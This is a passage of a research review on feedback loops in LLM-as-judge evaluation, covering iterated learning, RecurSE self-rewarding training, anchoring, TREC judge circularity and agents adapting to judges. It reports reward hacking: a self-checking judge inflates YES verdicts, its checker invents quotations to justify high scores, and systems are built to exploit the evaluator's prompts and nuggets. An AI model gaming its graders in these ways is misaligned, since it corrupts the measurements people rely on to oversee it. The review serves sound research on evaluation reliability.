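$$x' = 0.796x + 0.475(1-x).$$

The only fixed point is the prior, 0.7. If people train the first judge to use B, x starts at 0 and rises to 0.48, 0.63, 0.68 and 0.69 over four generations. This is the pull model again, with p = 0.7 and k = 0.68. The slope is 0.32, so the chain is a contraction and does not reinforce itself.

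Griffiths and Kalish prove the same result for any number of hypotheses and any amount of evidence, as long as the chain can move between all the hypotheses. The prior affects every judge, while what people taught the first judge enters the chain only once. If each new judge saw three verdicts instead of one, the slope would be 0.64, and the chain would still converge to 0.7, but more slowly. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that suitably designed training can keep the prior from taking over, although it cannot preserve the exact weights if the first learner's beliefs are a mixture.

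The probability that a judge holds a given standard settles, but the standard can still change from one judge to the next. A judge with standard A has a successor with standard B about a fifth of the time. In a large population where each new judge learns from a random predecessor, about 70% of the judges would end up with A and 30% with B, so most would favour long answers but a large minority would not.

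The proof assumes that all learners have the same prior, learn in the same way, and know how reliable the examples are. It also requires some noise or ambiguity in the verdicts. Without either, a single verdict would reveal a judge's standard, and every later judge would copy the first. The outcome would then depend only on where the chain started, not on the prior.

### Learners who pick the likeliest standard

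A learner could also adopt whichever hypothesis has the highest posterior. This can exaggerate the prior, but it doesn't always. In the chain above, a verdict for the shorter answer lowers the belief in A to 0.368, so a judge that picks the more likely standard adopts B. A verdict for the longer answer leads it to adopt A. Each judge therefore adopts the standard favored by the one verdict it saw. Both standards are equally likely to be passed on, so the long-run share of A is 50% and the prior has no effect on it.

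If judges follow their standard less than 70% of the time, a verdict for the shorter answer is too weak to outweigh the prior. Every new judge then adopts A, although the prior gives A only a 70% probability.

Uninformative verdicts have a similar effect. Suppose that reliability is 80% but half of the verdicts compare answers of equal length and so reveal nothing about A or B. A judge that sees one of these relies on its prior and adopts A. Griffiths and Kalish's formula then gives A a long-run share of 86% for every prior between 0.5 and 0.8, so a slight preference for A has as much influence as a strong one.

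Griffiths and Kalish found a more extreme case in a simulation with 260 miniature languages. Four were systematic, with each part of a word standing for part of the meaning, and 256 were arbitrary. The prior gave each group a total probability of 50%. Learners who sampled a language ended up choosing from each group half the time. Learners who picked the most probable language after a single example never picked an arbitrary one, because that group's half of the prior was split among 256 languages, leaving each with very little.

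Real judges may be closer to the second kind of learner. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can amount to picking the most likely hypothesis. If judges learn this way, a weak preference shared by new judges could take over wherever the old verdicts provide little evidence, and have no effect where they are clear.

### From languages to language models

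Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran such chains with GPT-4. In one task, GPT-4 predicted a random man's lifespan from his current age. A program then drew a new age between 1 and that prediction, and GPT-4 predicted again. Each task had 100 chains of 12 steps. Zhu and Griffiths estimated that the predictions settled into a stable distribution after two steps for lifespans and eleven for film earnings.

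In another task, GPT-4 saw ten coin flips and estimated the coin's chance of heads. The program then used that estimate to generate the next ten flips. The chains started with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, but most ended with estimates close to 0 or 100%. People show the same pattern. The prior only weakly affects any single estimate in this task, so repeating the task revealed a preference that one answer would hardly show.

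Zhu and Griffiths interpret the stable distributions as GPT-4's priors. This interpretation assumes that GPT-4 samples from its beliefs. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes models that sample from models that decide deterministically, and the convergence proof covers only models that sample. GPT-4's weights stayed fixed, so in these chains it resembles a judge that reads earlier verdicts in its prompt more than a judge that developers retrain on them.

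*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes retraining in chains of 300 generations, each with ten small neural networks that learned the meanings of words such as "some" and "most" from one another. Some kinds of meaning are slightly easier for a single network to learn, and the chains magnified that advantage even though they started from random meanings.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that large language models amplify their prior biases in every generation when they repeatedly learn from their own outputs. The proof assumes that a model's learning from examples in its prompt approximates Bayes' rule.

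Guo and colleagues then tested ten generations of retraining on two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each generation, the current model generated 50,000 passages, which they used to train the next model. They retrained the original base model each time, instead of the latest version, so that every learner began with the same prior, as in Griffiths and Kalish's theory.

One of their measures was how closely similarities in sentence structure followed similarities in meaning. With no filter, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The simple two-standard chain cannot produce such a reversal, because its probability moves towards the prior from one side. When they started from artificially regular text, the score again rose, from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33, so the early rise was not just the removal of noise from the original text.

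Keeping a random 70% of the passages did not sustain the structure, but keeping the best 70% did. A larger model picked the best passages by scoring whether a reader could answer questions from each one, follow its logic and summarise it. This fixed judge helped preserve a useful property of the text, probably because it tested whether the text communicated anything. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the judge had also learned from the passages.

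For a chain of judges to drift to a shared bias in the way the theory describes, most of each new judge's training verdicts would have to come from earlier judges. The new judges would need similar starting preferences, which is likely if developers keep returning to the same base model. The verdicts would have to leave room for doubt about the standard, because a judge that copied its teacher exactly would not drift. Finally, the starting preferences would have to differ from the human standard. Models get many of their preferences from text that people wrote, so on some questions drifting towards those preferences could correct an early judge's mistakes.

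### RecurSE: a judge that scores its own judging

Unlike these experiments, *RecurSE* trained a judge, using rewards that the judge produced itself. Its developers, at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Meituan, trained models to check answers against lists of written criteria.

Training has two passes. In the first, the model reads a request, an answer and the criteria, then explains its reasoning and gives a YES or NO for each criterion. It does this eight times for the same answer. In the second pass, a copy of the same model, called the checker, reads each attempt and scores it from 0 to 4 for how well it applied the criteria. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the average of the eight. The checker receives the updated weights after every step, so the judge and the source of its reward both change each time. The rewards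 involve no human labels and no other model.

In the developers' first design, the checker also answered YES or NO, and the judge's reward was the checker's share of YES answers. The judge and the checker had the same weights, so training that made the judge more likely to write YES did the same to the checker. Between steps 10 and 100, the judge's share of YES verdicts rose from 73% to 79% and its reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, but its accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points.

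The developers describe the checker's score S as

$$S = aU + bB + \varepsilon,$$

where U is the quality of the judge's reasoning, B is the tendency to write YES and ε is noise. The shortcut works through b. Having the checker give a score from 0 to 4 instead of a YES or NO weakens that connection, although the developers do not claim that it removes it. With the separate scale, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.66 over the same steps, accuracy rose by 6.3 points, and the share of YES verdicts fell slightly.

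The shortcut is the clearest mechanism for self-reinforcement in these experiments, because a stronger tendency to say YES directly raises the reward for saying YES. The reported figures show that the tendency grew, but not whether it grew faster as it became stronger. Changing the format of the score stopped it.

### Gains and late decline

With the separate scale, the judge improved and then got worse. The table shows the main model's (Qwen3.5-9B) results before training, at step 130 and at the end. The first row covers the hardest criteria for 100 requests, with human-verified answers. The last four rows give results from tests on other kinds of material.

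| Test | Before | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria, 100 requests | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria, same requests | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| RubricBench (picking the better answer) | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| ProfBench (professional tasks) | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| CheckEval (summaries; correlation with human ratings) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

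At step 130, the judge was better than the original on every test. By step 200, it had improved further on the hard criteria but had become worse on everything else, and it was worse than the original on ProfBench, CheckEval and the full set of criteria. A developer who tracked only the hard criteria would have missed this decline and kept training.

The checker had deteriorated in the meantime. Its average error on the four-point scale fell from 1.64 to 1.03 by step 130, then rose to 1.32. Late in training it gave scores of 3 or 4 to mediocre reasoning, and it sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score. When all eight attempts get similar scores, the judge gets little information about which reasoning was better.

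To catch this, the developers track a number that they call pairwise advantage validity:

$$V = \frac{A + 2(1-e)}{3}.$$

A is the judge's accuracy on the hard criteria, and e is the checker's average error divided by 4. The checker's term counts double because training compares attempts, and the error in the difference between two scores can be as large as the sum of their errors. From the reported figures, V rises from about 0.60 to 0.74 at step 130 and falls to about 0.70 by step 200, while A keeps rising. The 95% interval at step 130 runs from 0.69 to 0.80, so the fall in V would not be convincing on its own, but the declines on the other tests make it more convincing.

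The developers compared rules for choosing when to stop training. For each rule, they measured how far the chosen version fell short of the best result at any step, averaged over the four outside tests. The version with the highest V fell 1.2 points short, while the version with the highest accuracy on the hard criteria fell 5.4 points short. The advantage of using V comes from one model, though, and on a second, Gemma-4-E4B, both rules picked step 160.

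The late decline was also much milder in Gemma and the larger Qwen3.6-27B. At the end of training, both were still better than their original versions on all four outside tests. The larger Qwen trained for only 75 steps, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point, so its training may have ended before a decline began.

Keeping the checker fixed did not reliably stop the judge from getting worse. With a checker that never changed, the 9B judge ended at 76.0% on HealthBench, well below its starting point. With a fixed 27B model as the checker, it did slightly better than the self-checked judge on RubricBench and CheckEval but worse on HealthBench. A third variant rewarded the judge for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts, instead of checking its reasoning. Its accuracy on the hard criteria rose to 65.3% and then fell to 56.5%, below where it began.

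The developers also used the step-130 judge to label training data for Qwen3.6-27B. The resulting model scored 81.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 80.9% before this training and 79.0% after training on the original judge's labels. In this case, the judge's improvement carried over to the candidate trained on its labels.

*RecurSE* therefore counts against a strong form of premise 3, in which a judge that learns from itself must get worse with each generation. It also gives some support to premise 4. The reward needed no human labels, but deciding when to stop required them, and those labels cover only about 250 criteria. The criteria never changed, so the experiment shows a judge getting better and then worse at applying a written standard. It does not show the judge adopting a new standard, or several judges ending up with the same one.

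### Judges that see earlier scores

Earlier verdicts can influence a judge without retraining if they appear in its prompt, for example when a judge sees a revised draft along with the old draft's score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether the old score affects the new one. In psychology, anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen.

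Eight model judges scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a history in the prompt. The history described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which was actually a random number below 4. An independent judge's average should be the same either way. Across 185,271 valid evaluations, seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the history. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. With a pass mark of 4, the share of texts accepted fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

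Whether this could build up over several rounds depends on how strongly a judge responds to the size of the earlier score. For one short story, showing GPT-4.1 a history lowered its average score from 5.00 to 4.36, and it made almost no difference where the earlier score fell between 1.0 and 3.9. For a text about relativity, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.27 points. If every judge in a chain saw only the latest score and responded this way, a one-point difference between two starting scores would shrink to 0.27 points after one round and 0.07 after two, so early scores would soon stop mattering.

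Kapetanovic and colleagues did not run a chain. The earlier scores in their prompts were always below the pass mark, so the experiment cannot show whether a high earlier score would make judges more generous. The prompt with the score also contained an attempt number, which may explain part of the effect.

The same researchers found that errors can pass more directly from one judge to another when the second sees the first's label. A company had used Llama 3 8B to sort marketing messages by whether they complied with its rules, and people had labelled 441 of them. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 messages that Llama had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when it didn't see Llama's label and 11.3% when it did. The researchers also showed GPT-4.1 wrong labels for a second group of messages, which Llama had classified correctly. GPT-4.1 classified 167 of these correctly on its own, but switched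 to the wrong label on 17 of them when it was shown.

A warning to ignore the earlier verdict eliminated the loss of accuracy in the second group but did not reduce the drop in scores for the relativity text. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that drop larger. If the judge does not need earlier verdicts for its task, leaving them out of the prompt prevents them from influencing it this way.

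### Rewriting a judge's instructions

Developers can also change a judge's standard by changing its instructions, and some have another model do this. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes this process for a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. A language model acting as an optimiser repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, reran the judge and kept the version whose ratings were closest to a set of reference ratings.

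In an early version, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the surrounding software silently entered a 3 for every quality. Most of the reference ratings were fairly close to 3, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the placeholder as the best guide. A person noticed the mistake during an audit. The reference ratings came from outside the judge, but they did not prevent this mistake because the software fault let a useless judge score well against them. Wahi's remedy is to let mechanical checks reject a change even when a model approves it. A check that the judge still returned ratings in the required format would have been enough here.

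Ordinary rewriting of the judge's prompt improved agreement little and caused no steady drift. Over five rounds on 54 code directories, Wahi tried stricter definitions, caps on the scores for certain defects and instructions to verify each step. The judge's exact agreement with the reference ratings stayed between 43% and 46%. In the sixth round, the judge had to give its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 52% (28 directories, up from 25 at the start). These are single runs on a small set, although repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by no more than one case.

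Agreement on the smaller tuning set was misleading. One version of the instructions reached 80% agreement on the 15 directories that Wahi used for tuning but only 52% on all 54.

The reference ratings also came partly from a model. Senior engineers rated 15 directories. Wahi then tuned a strong model to within 0.3 points of their ratings on average and used it to rate the other 39. For those 39, the optimiser was tuning one model to match another's ratings, including any systematic errors in them.

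## Loops observed in retrieval contests and adapting agents

Most of the loops so far ran on one or two models in a researcher's experiment. Retrieval contests are closer to how a field works in practice, because dozens of teams build systems and a single judge can grade them all. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the annual Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where teams receive the same queries and documents, and human assessors grade what their systems find. In 2024, the LLM judge UMBRELA also graded the results.

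*UMBRELA* (2024) describes its judge as an open-source reproduction of the relevance assessor behind Microsoft's Bing. The judge gives a query and some passages to GPT-4o, which grades each passage for relevance. A search engine could use the same grades to rank the passages.

### Reranking with the judge

The 2024 contest had 75 entries, each with a ranked list of 100 passages for every query. Both sets of grades were the basis for the same score, NDCG, which rises when the most relevant passages come first and reaches 1 for the best possible order. To compare the two resulting rankings of systems, Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, use Kendall's τ. If the rankings agree on the order of C pairs of systems and disagree on D pairs, then

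$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

The rank correlation τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite rankings. For all 75 entries, τ was 0.89. An earlier analysis had concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated a contest in which every team had built UMBRELA into its system. They sorted each entry's passages by UMBRELA grade, kept the original order among ties, and scored the new lists with both sets of grades.

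Scores consistently rose under human grading. The same thing had happened in the real contest, where Clarke's team used a similar LLM judge to reorder the organisers' baseline results, moving them from ninth place to fourth in the human ranking. These gains are real, since the people grading the passages had no connection to the judge.

Under UMBRELA's own grading, the gains looked much larger. Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95, which is close to perfect, while human grades put the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. The two rankings also agreed less than before:

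| Systems compared (best by human grade) | τ before reranking | τ after reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top 60, the share of pairs in opposite order rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top 20, agreement was already poor before anyone added the judge, and reranking made it only slightly worse, so most of the added disagreement was lower in the ranking.

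For the five best reranked systems, τ was −0.40, so UMBRELA and the human assessors disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs. A random order would do at least as badly about a quarter of the time, and the assessors had graded only 27 queries. The result suggests that UMBRELA could no longer tell which of these systems were better, not that it preferred the worse ones.

Circularity may not explain the whole drop in τ. Sorting every list by the same grades probably made the systems more alike, and similar systems are hard for any judge to rank. Reranking with one model and grading with an unrelated one would help separate the two causes.

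The simulation is also an extreme case, because every system used the exact grades that later determined its score. Clarke's team had entered a less direct version in the real contest, built to exploit the automatic grading. It pooled passages from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade and compare them, using a different prompt from UMBRELA's. UMBRELA ranked this entry fifth, while people ranked it 28th, so grades similar to UMBRELA's were enough to inflate its ranking.

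All of this supports premise 2, that verdicts change later candidates, and shows that the change can damage a ranking. It doesn't support premise 3, that the error grows with each generation. Sorting the passages by UMBRELA grade a second time would change nothing, so this loop stops changing the ranking after one generation. The error could grow only if builders did more than sort by grade, for example by training their search engines to find more of the passages that UMBRELA overrates.

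### What evaluation secrets are worth

Builders usually know something about the evaluator, but not its exact grades. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a system can gain from knowing particular parts of an evaluation. Systems had to write reports with citations, drawing on ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Persian. For each of 19 requests, human assessors had written about 10 to 20 "nuggets", questions that a good report should answer, such as how much a court ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff. An LLM judge called Auto-ARGUE checks which nuggets a report answers and whether the cited documents support its sentences.

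The researchers built a system called Crucible, which writes its own nuggets, finds passages that answer them and assembles the report from those passages. They then gave it three kinds of knowledge:

- **The scoring method.** Crucible's design follows Auto-ARGUE's measures. It scored 16 to 100% higher than GINGER, a nugget-based system designed for a different evaluation. The two systems differ in other ways too, so this is the weakest of the three comparisons.
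- **The judge's prompts.** Crucible ran the judge's own citation check on its draft sentences and discarded those that failed. Its score for citation support rose by 18 to 20%.
- **The nuggets.** With the assessors' nuggets in place of its own, Crucible answered 44 to 59% more of them. When it also used the judge's prompts, its scores on all four measures reached 0.97 to 0.99.

Dietz and colleagues do not regard the near-perfect scores as real achievements, because the scores assume a worst case in which a system can guess every nugget. Crucible did guess some without help. The researchers expect guessed and actual nuggets to overlap more when a language model proposes the nuggets and people only edit them. Keeping labels secret offers little protection if the builder's model would have written the same ones.

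The team also entered versions of Crucible in several TREC contests in 2025. In one graded by Auto-ARGUE, a model judge, the citation filter raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99. In another, people checked the citations and again found improvement, with successive versions scoring 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. Auto-ARGUE's score for filtered reports was 0.19 higher than the best human-graded score, but the two contests set different tasks, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the graders differ.

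### The knowledge ceiling

The knowledge ceiling that Dietz describes can hide differences between the best systems. Suppose a complete answer to a medical question contains ten facts, but the judge recognises only six as relevant. A system that supplies those six gets the same full marks as one that supplies all ten. The judge ranks systems well while most supply three or four facts, but once several supply all six, its scores don't show which is best.

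If including the other four facts has no downside, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring version has no reason to add or drop them, so progress on them is left to chance. If answers have a word limit, those facts take up space that could go to content that raises the judge's score. Selection then tends to remove them, and the ceiling becomes a bias against facts outside the judge's knowledge.

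Dietz suggests improving some good systems with judge components, then testing whether the judge can still tell the better systems from the best. The results so far are inconclusive. In the UMBRELA simulation, the judge's scores for the top twelve systems were within 0.05 of each other, but so were the human scores. The 2025 citation scores look more like a ceiling, since the judge's scores ranged only from 0.97 to 0.99 while human scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. However, these systems had used the judge's own check as a filter, and that circularity alone would bunch the scores in the same way.

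Newer contest data show no ceiling. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports human grades for 46 retrieval entries on 22 requests, alongside grades from a panel of models that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People and models chose the same ten best entries. Human scores for these ten ranged from 0.625 to 0.693, and the models' scores ranged from 0.598 to 0.676, a slightly wider spread.

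The two rankings ordered 11 of the 45 pairs among those ten entries differently, which gives a τ of 0.51. Ten of the 11 disagreements were among six entries whose human scores differed by less than 0.013. With only 22 requests, gaps that small could easily be due to chance, so the low τ is weak evidence of judge bias.

### An agent that adapts to its judge

A second group of experiments follows one agent over many rounds of feedback. Liu (2026), in *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse*, gave an agent 11 prompting strategies, such as "solve step by step" or "think outside the box". Only the probability of using each strategy changed during the experiment, while the underlying model, DeepSeek-chat, stayed the same.

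All strategies start with a weight of 1/11. In each round, the agent picks a strategy at random according to the weights and answers a task with it. It also answers the task with the step-by-step strategy, which serves as a fixed baseline. A judge, usually another model such as GPT-4o, picks the better answer. *EPC* (2026), a protocol for these experiments, gives the update for the chosen strategy s as

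$$w_s \leftarrow \max(0.001,\; w_s + \alpha),$$

where α is 0.08 after a win and −0.04 after a loss. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Liu describes a different rule, in which a win multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.08 and a loss multiplies it by 0.96. But in Liu's first run with GPT-4o as the judge, the step-by-step strategy reached 48% of the total weight after 16 rounds. Under that rule, even 16 wins in a row would have brought it only to about 26%, so the experiments seem to have used addition instead.

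To find out whether preferences learned on one kind of task carry over to another, Liu compares two histories. In one, the agent starts with equal weights and spends 30 rounds on visual tasks, most of which describe a scene in words instead of showing an image. Call its final weights $w_V$. In the other, the agent first spends 30 rounds on text tasks and then 30 on visual ones, and ends with weights $w_{T\to V}$. The coupling coefficient is the distance between the two end states, relative to the size of the first:

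$$\gamma_{T\to V} = \frac{\lVert w_{T\to V} - w_V\rVert}{\lVert w_V\rVert}.$$

Both histories end with 30 rounds of the same kind of task and the same judge. If the judge drew the agent towards one mix of strategies within those 30 rounds, the end states would nearly coincide and γ would be close to 0. A high γ therefore shows path dependence and counts against a single attractor that the agent reaches in 30 rounds. A slower attractor remains possible, because if each round closed 2% of the gap between the two histories, 55% of it would remain after 30 rounds.

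In May 2026, eight repetitions with GPT-4o gave an average γ of 1.18, with values from 0.74 to 1.74. Liu calls this strong coupling and attributes it to the judge's preferences.

### A judge that tosses a coin

A judge with no preferences at all would produce about the same number. Suppose that the judge decides each round by tossing a coin. Let H be the sum of the squared weights, which is 1/11 when all strategies are equal and 1 when a single strategy has all the weight. If one ignores the 0.001 minimum, the update shrinks 1 − H by about 0.36% per round on average. H is then about 0.18 after 30 rounds and 0.27 after 60. The two histories are independent, so the average product of their weights, summed over strategies, stays at 1/11. This gives

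$$\gamma \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.27 + 0.18 - 2/11}{0.18}} \approx 1.2.$$

The distance comes from chance early picks that the update rule reinforces. A win adds twice as much as a loss removes, so a strategy gains 0.02 on average each time the agent picks it, whatever its quality. The agent then becomes more likely to pick the same strategies again, and two histories drift towards different favourites. The judge's preferences play no part in this path dependence.

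Liu ran a coin-toss simulation of how concentrated the weights become, but not of γ. Concentration was measured as the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. It was 0.72 in the simulation after 16 rounds, compared with 1.46 in the first GPT-4o run. That GPT-4o run is the best evidence in these papers of a real preference, here for step-by-step answers, but it is a single run.

Liu also repeated the second phase on the same kind of task as the first and found smaller distances. If this control uses the same formula, it compares a set of weights with a later version of itself, so it understates how far apart two independent runs would end up. The study lacks a control that compares two separate runs on the same tasks.

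The strategies may have made little difference to the answers the judge was comparing. The follow-up paper, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), compared the wording of 60 answers. Two answers written with the same strategy were hardly more similar than two written with different ones (0.066 against 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1). The reference prompt in *EPC* shows the judge the name of the strategy and only the first 300 characters of each answer, so a preference measured this way could be for the name or the opening line.

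### Eight exact zeros

In June, Liu repeated the GPT-4o experiment with the same protocol, and γ was exactly 0 in both directions in all eight runs. On 27 June, new runs with the same named version of GPT-4o gave high values again, such as 0.99 and 1.17 for the two directions. Liu concludes that OpenAI had updated the model without announcing it and that measurements of a commercial judge can become outdated within weeks.

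An exact zero for γ is better explained by weights that never moved than by weights that were updated. If the weights never move, every phase ends where it began, at 1/11 for each strategy, and γ is exactly 0. If they were updated, two histories would end with slightly different weights even if the judge always gave the same verdict, because the agent picks its strategies at random. The agent also couldn't have settled so completely on one strategy that this difference disappeared, because 30 straight wins would bring a strategy only to 91%. Under the protocol in *EPC*, the weights never move if the software can't read the judge's replies, because it records an unreadable reply as a tie and leaves the weights unchanged.

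Other results suggest the same kind of fault. Liu mentions a GPT-4o test in which the weights had not moved (a concentration of 0) and the accuracy of the answers was also 0, and excludes it as a data artifact. When DeepSeek-chat judged its own answers, 29 of 30 runs gave exactly 0 and the other gave 0.996 in one direction. If self-judging really weakened the effect, one would expect many small nonzero values.

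The clearest sign is in the results for Qwen-plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Liu had planned 30 runs, but the account ran out of credit after seven. The five nonzero runs averaged 1.119 in one direction and 0.988 in the other. The later paper lists 30 runs, 83% of them zero, with averages of 0.187 and 0.165, and treats them as a larger replication in which the effect had collapsed. Averaging the five earlier nonzero runs with 25 zeros gives exactly those figures. The 25 zeros are most likely runs that never produced usable verdicts.

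The silent-update explanation also requires that the update was reversed within the month, because the high values came back. Liu had used a dated version of GPT-4o, and a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* quotes an earlier assurance that the company does not change dated versions in ways that affect their outputs. Although this is only a promise, it makes a temporary update less likely.

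Liu reached GPT-4o through third-party gateways, so the model that replied may not have been GPT-4o. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model endpoints sold by three such gateways, and 11 failed a check of whether they were the advertised model. The paper masks the gateways' names, so it is unclear whether Liu used any of them. A substitute model would not by itself produce exact zeros. But the protocol limits the judge's reply to ten tokens (a few words), so a model that began with an explanation might be cut off before its verdict. In that case, a change of model and a software fault would both have contributed to the zeros.

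Knowing how many replies in June were unreadable would probably settle the question. *EPC* requires researchers to report this number, but Liu's paper omits it. Until someone recovers it, the June zeros are better treated as missing data than as evidence that a judge's influence disappeared.

### The record that does not exist yet

Neither setting follows a field over time as it adopts a judge. The UMBRELA simulation covers one generation, and Liu's agent adapts for at most 100 rounds to a judge that is supposed to stay fixed. To observe the loop the argument describes, researchers would need three kinds of data from the same contest over several years: which entries contain a judge similar to the evaluator, how far the evaluator's ranking moves from the human one, and fresh human grades for each year's entries. Rising scores could simply mean better systems, so researchers would need the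 human grades to check. They would also need to know which entries contain a similar judge, because growing disagreement with the human ranking could come from harder queries or a weaker judge.

TREC has both human and model grades for two consecutive years, but they don't form such a record. Between 2024 and 2025, the organisers replaced short queries with requests several sentences long and moved from a single judge to a panel. Upadhyay and colleagues list the general design of each entry, but not whether the entry contains one of the models that graded it.

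## How to tell an attractor from agreement

A record like that might show judges agreeing more each year, but agreement has several possible causes. Suppose that two LLM judges give the same yes-or-no verdict on about 90% of answers. At least five explanations fit:

- They are right. Two judges that each match the human standard on 95% of answers and err independently agree on 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²).
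- They learned from the same training data, mistakes included. Two judges that are each right only 70% of the time agree on 90% if both are right on 65% and both are wrong on 25%.
- They copy one another. If the second judge sees the first one's verdict, repeats it 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, they agree on 90%.
- They have stopped discriminating between good and bad answers. Two judges that each pass a random 95% of answers agree on 90.5%.
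- A loop has pulled them together. They agreed on 60% a few generations ago, and each has since learned from the other's verdicts.

Cohen's κ detects only the simplest version of the fourth case, in which the judges agree 90.5% of the time, the rate expected by chance, so κ is 0. If both judges instead pass exactly the answers with tidy formatting, κ is 1 even though they ignore quality.

Language model judges do not always agree. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 research papers, and the rank correlations between them ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. When accurate models do make similar errors, training data is one possible cause, because Kim and colleagues found such errors even across developers and architectures.

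Peer review shows signs of the fourth explanation. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that AI reviewers for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, agreed too much both within and across papers. Reviewers that write much the same about every paper will agree with each other, but their reviews give the organisers little information. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a finding that fully AI-generated reviews use a narrower range of ratings and fail to separate good papers from bad ones. In the conference's own ratings from 2023 to 2025, the spread among reviews of the same paper fell from 2.27 to 2.05, which means reviewers agreed more. But the spread between papers also fell, from 0.73 to 0.49, so the ratings distinguished less between papers. The cause is unclear from the ratings, and could be AI assistance, a change in the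 submissions or something else.

### What verdicts alone can identify

In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) ask what researchers could learn from unlimited verdicts without any human labels. A simplex here is the set of all the ways to divide a judge's verdicts among the available scores, and each candidate is a point in it. The simplex is a line segment with two scores and a triangle with three.

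When there are only two scores, such as pass and fail, verdicts can be used to rank the candidates but not to measure how good they are. The lenient judge described earlier passes 94% of the answers from a system that is right 90% of the time, and 86% of those from a system that is right half the time. A perfect judge would return the same pass rates for two systems that are right 94% and 86% of the time. The better system ranks first in both cases, but nobody could use the verdicts to tell which case is real, even with more judges.

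Vossler and colleagues prove that the candidates' order can be recovered whenever at least one judge is equally strict with every candidate and fails incorrect answers more often than correct ones. The result also holds for judges that treat only their own answers differently, as long as there are two such judges and at least four candidates.

With three or more scores, even the order can be unrecoverable. Suppose a judge scores two systems' answers as follows:

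| Score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (poor) | 10% | 10% |
| 2 (middling) | 60% | 30% |
| 3 (excellent) | 30% | 60% |

If the judge is accurate, B is better, averaging 2.5 to A's 2.2. But the judge might give a 3 to middling answers that sound confident and a 2 to excellent answers that admit uncertainty. In that case the true averages are reversed and A is better. The accurate judge and the biased one both apply the same rule to each system and give a 1 only to poor answers. Ten judges that favor confidence in this way would agree perfectly and still rank the systems in the wrong order. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities only by using knowledge about the judge from another source.

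A feedback loop can invalidate the result for two scores as well, since it requires the judge to be equally strict with every candidate. Once some systems have adapted to the judge, it passes a larger share of their bad answers than of other systems'. An evaluator cannot tell from the verdicts alone when this has happened.

Agreement is also uninformative about what every judge missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) works through a hypothetical conference where three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts then accept 120 of the 200. From these totals alone, the reviewers could have missed anywhere between none and 800 acceptable papers. The overlaps between reviewers help. Leave out every paper that the third reviewer nominated. Among the acceptable papers that remain, the first two reviewers each found 30 that the other missed, and they found 6 in common. If they searched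 independently, they both missed about

$$\frac{30\times 30}{6} = 150.$$

If the three reviewers tend to find the same papers, the 6 papers in common make them look more thorough than they were, and they missed more than 150 acceptable papers. They therefore found at most 44% of the acceptable papers (120 of 270). Only an audit of the papers nobody nominated would confirm the misses.

Comparing judges with each other can also miss a bias they all share. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used judges from three companies to check AI-written reviews, and tested whether each judge disagreed with the other two in favour of its own model family. According to the benchmark's documentation, a prose style that all three judges like would raise every system's results alike, and this test would not detect it.

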